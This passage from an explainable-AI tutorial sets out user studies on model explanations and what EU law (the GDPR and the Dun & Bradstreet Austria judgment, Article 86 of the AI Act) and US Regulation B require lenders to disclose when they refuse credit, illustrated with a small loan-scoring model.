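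People's satisfaction with an explanation can differ from how well they perform with it, because they can judge some of its qualities only by testing it. A reader can see whether a list is short, familiar and well written, but not whether it is faithful or leaves out an interaction. An applicant would presumably give the same rating to the identical lists from 2a + 3bc and 2a + 1.5b + 1.5c, though she might predict some of the first model's decisions wrongly. A questionnaire wouldn't reveal this problem because it doesn't ask her to make predictions.

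### The features or the rest of the explanation?

Most of these experiments kept the features the same and changed something else. Baer and colleagues moved the heatmap, which changed its faithfulness, and the experiment on bicycle rentals changed how the display showed interactions. Both changes considerably affected how well people predicted a model, which is good evidence that people need more than features they can understand. Haag compared predictions with and without whole explanations, so the small effect can't be attributed to the features or to any other single part.

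The study by Rossberg and colleagues and the evaluation of the Pyreal software both changed the features, but they measured opinions. The Blackjack experiment measured decisions, but the players who saw concepts received extra information as well as understandable words, so either could have helped them.

A cleaner test would give all participants the same model and relevance scores, but show half of them feature names such as "no missed payments" and the other half codes such as "x30". All of them would predict the model's decisions and look for faults in the model. The names might make little difference to the predictions, since an auditor with the formula could work those out without knowing what the features mean. Names should matter much more for finding faults, because nobody can tell that a classifier shouldn't rely on a feature without knowing that the feature is, for example, snow.

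## What the law requires an explanation to contain

Lenders in the European Union and the United States must explain some refusals, whether or not the explanation improves anyone's decisions. A good test of each rule is the loan applicant who lacked only a long credit history and was refused with a score of 2. Her Shapley values were 2 for income and 0 for the other two features, so a list of contributing features would include only her income.

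### A refused phone contract in Vienna

The leading European case began when a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known in court papers as CK, a contract costing €10 a month. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered Dun & Bradstreet to give her meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company challenged the order in court, arguing that it had a trade secret to protect and did not have to tell her anything more.

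The company had given her a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting". This explanation resembled a list of features with relevance scores. In 2019 an Austrian federal court found that it did not let her understand how the company had arrived at its prediction.

The information also appeared to be false. A second court, in Vienna, noted that the score CK received showed very good credit standing, while the actual assessment had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month. This court had to decide exactly what the company should disclose, and appointed an expert, who recommended four things:

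- the personal data used, such as date of birth, address and sex;
- the mathematical formula behind the score;
- the value CK received for each factor;
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value.

The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had produced with the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check all this. The Vienna court asked the EU's highest court what the law required.

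### The right to an explanation in the GDPR

Article 15(1)(h) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them. The decisions must be made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of an online credit application. People can usually also contest the decision, give their point of view and ask for a human to step in.

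In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The judges compared how different language versions express "meaningful". The Dutch and Portuguese versions use words for "useful", the Romanian version uses a word for "relevant", and the English and German words can mean both easy to understand and of some value. The judges treated these meanings as complementary, so an explanation must be useful to people as well as understandable.

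The judgment gives several indications of what an explanation must contain:

- A complex formula, such as an algorithm, is not enough, and neither is a detailed description of every step. Neither is concise and intelligible. ResNet's 50 million parameters would clearly fail.
- The person must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. A complicated model does not excuse the company from explaining it.
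- For a credit profile, the national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual.
- If the assessment really did differ from what the company told CK, the company has to explain the difference.

The judges based these requirements mainly on the right to contest a decision, which is of little use to someone who doesn't know the reasons for the decision. They did not require companies to test whether people understand an explanation, and experiments suggest that people are poor judges of their own understanding.

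An explanation that listed only the loan applicant's income would be insufficient, because it wouldn't show that the lender had also used her credit history and payment record. Listing those two factors with values of zero would solve that problem, but she might well conclude that her short credit history had not affected the decision. The formula 2a + 3bc is much simpler than most algorithms, but it would mean little to her unless she also knew the threshold for approval and what each letter stood for.

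The lender could instead tell her what would have happened if one item had been different. With a longer history, she would have scored 5 and got the loan. With no steady income she would have scored 0, and with a missed payment she would still have scored 2, so neither change would have helped. The model is so small that the lender can also state its whole decision rule in one sentence, which is to approve applicants with a credit history of over five years and no missed payments. She has a right to know which data the lender used, so it should also tell her that it used her income, even though income never changes the decision.

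No such sentence exists for a model with 400 features, so the lender would have to choose which changes to report, and the judgment offers little help with that choice. The words "actually applied" also make it risky to explain a decision using a stand-in model, as LIME does, without checking the explanation against the real model.

### Trade secrets

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person requesting the explanation may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The judges ruled this out because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case, and the result should not be a refusal to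 provide any information.

The lender might therefore be allowed to keep its weights secret, but it could hardly refuse to tell the loan applicant that a longer credit history would have been enough for approval. A counterfactual like this also helps with faithfulness, because an authority that has the formula can check it with a single calculation, although the applicant can't check it without access to the model.

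### Article 86 of the AI Act

If a loan officer looks at the model's score and makes the decision herself, the decision may not count as solely automated, and the applicant may need a different right. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers decisions that people make with the help of a model. According to the text on the European Commission's *Article 86* page, a person can request an explanation if three conditions hold:

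- An organisation based the decision on the output of a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III of the Act. The annex includes credit scoring and recruitment, as Paul, Weiss note in *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*, though Article 86 leaves out one of its categories, critical infrastructure.
- The decision has legal effects or affects the person in a similarly significant way.
- The person considers that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights.

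The deployer, the organisation that used the system, must then explain clearly and meaningfully the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide the same right. According to a contribution published by AlgoSoc, the article's practical impact may be limited, partly because the GDPR contains an equivalent right.

A list of features would meet at most half of this duty. The lender would also have to tell the applicant that a model had given her a score of 2, that the officer had seen this score, and how much it had influenced the decision. If the officer had reasons of her own, the main ones would belong in the explanation too. The article does not define "main elements", but they presumably include the short credit history, since it was the only item that would have changed the model's result. The European consumer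 organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that the explanation must enable people to challenge the decision effectively. If courts agree, they will probably expect something close to the counterfactual that the GDPR judgment suggests.

### Does Article 86 apply yet?

Read literally, Article 86 of the AI Act already applies. A consumer manual on the website of Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), gave 2 August 2026 as the date it would begin to apply. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* gives the same date for the Act becoming generally applicable. A week before that date, the EU's Digital Omnibus on AI, officially *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), came into force and postponed parts of the Act. For Annex III systems, it moved the first three sections of Chapter III to 2 December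 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which it did not postpone.

But a lender could argue that no credit model legally counts as high-risk until December 2027, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of the law. This argument may fail, because Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III. The EU also gave delays in technical standards and national authorities as its reasons for the postponement, and neither delay prevents a lender from explaining a refusal.

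The second argument is stronger because it rests on a transitional rule, Article 111(2), which the Omnibus also amended. The Act now applies to high-risk systems that were on the market or in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly afterwards. A private lender that was already using 2a + 3bc in 2026 could apparently keep using it for years without owing anyone an explanation under Article 86. Public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if their systems don't change.

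Until a court settles the matter, a refused applicant should rely on the GDPR if she can. The EU is also considering changes to the GDPR, which were still under negotiation when the AI Omnibus came into force, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

### Principal reasons under Regulation B

The American rule comes much closer to the tutorial's definition of an explanation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, entitle a refused applicant to a statement of the specific, principal reasons, whether a formula or a person made the decision. The lender has 30 days from receiving a complete application to notify her, and must either include the reasons or tell her she can ask for them. America's Credit Unions point out in *Adverse Action... What's the Reason?* that the lender can't simply say she failed to reach a qualifying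 score. "You scored 2 and needed 3" would therefore be unlawful as the only reason.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the federal agency responsible for the regulation, publishes an official commentary on it. Its *Comment for 1002.9* requires the lender to give reasons that accurately describe the factors it actually scored, and to include every principal factor. The lender must disclose a factor such as "age of automobile" even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary sets no fixed number of reasons but describes more than four as unlikely to help.

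The lender does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. In the commentary's example, the lender can write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". For the loan applicant, a statement of reasons that lists only one interpretable feature, "length of credit history", would satisfy the rule.

### Guidance on complex models

The CFPB had published guidance for lenders with models more complicated than this one. Its *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) covered refusals based on complex algorithms, and Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of sample refusal forms. Compliance Alliance quotes a warning from the second circular that overly broad or vague reasons break the law.

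The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. They were among 67 documents withdrawn that day, and the National Consumer Law Center (NCLC) notes that the agency did not dispute the content of any of them. It withdrew them because it had adopted a policy of not issuing guidance.

The withdrawal did not change Regulation B or its commentary, so a lender that uses a neural network still has to give specific and accurate reasons. The CFPB amended the regulation with effect from July 2026, but the main changes listed in Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* concern discrimination, the discouragement of applicants and special-purpose credit programmes, not the duty to give reasons.

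### Choosing the principal reason

Under the commentary, a lender can choose the reasons in several ways. One is to find the factors on which the applicant's score falls furthest below the average for people who only just passed. This is easy when a lender adds up separate points for each factor, but the loan model multiplies credit history by payment record, so neither has a separate score.

Suppose the lender uses Shapley values as the missing points and sets absent merits to 0. The only people who just pass, with a score of 3, lack a steady income but have the other two merits.

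| | Steady income | Long history | No missed payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused applicant | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Applicant who just passes | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Difference | +2 | −1.5 | −1.5 |

The credit history and the payment record tie for first place, so the lender might give both as reasons, even though the applicant has never missed a payment. The model did score both factors, but she could waste time looking for an error in her payment record.

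Using the average applicant from the earlier example as the baseline avoids this mistake. This applicant's Shapley values are then 1 for income, −1.125 for credit history and 0.375 for payments. Credit history is the only feature with a negative value, so it is the only reason to give. Instead of computing relevance scores, the lender could change one feature at a time, which also shows that only a longer credit history would have changed the decision.

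A list of features can meet the American rule, Regulation B, if it names the features that counted against the applicant and the lender has checked them against the model. She would still not learn from it that she needed more than five years of credit history, or that a long history counts only alongside a clean payment record. Lenders whose models combine the same features differently could send her the same notice. She could ask the lender how her history counted against her, but Regulation B would not require the lender to answer.
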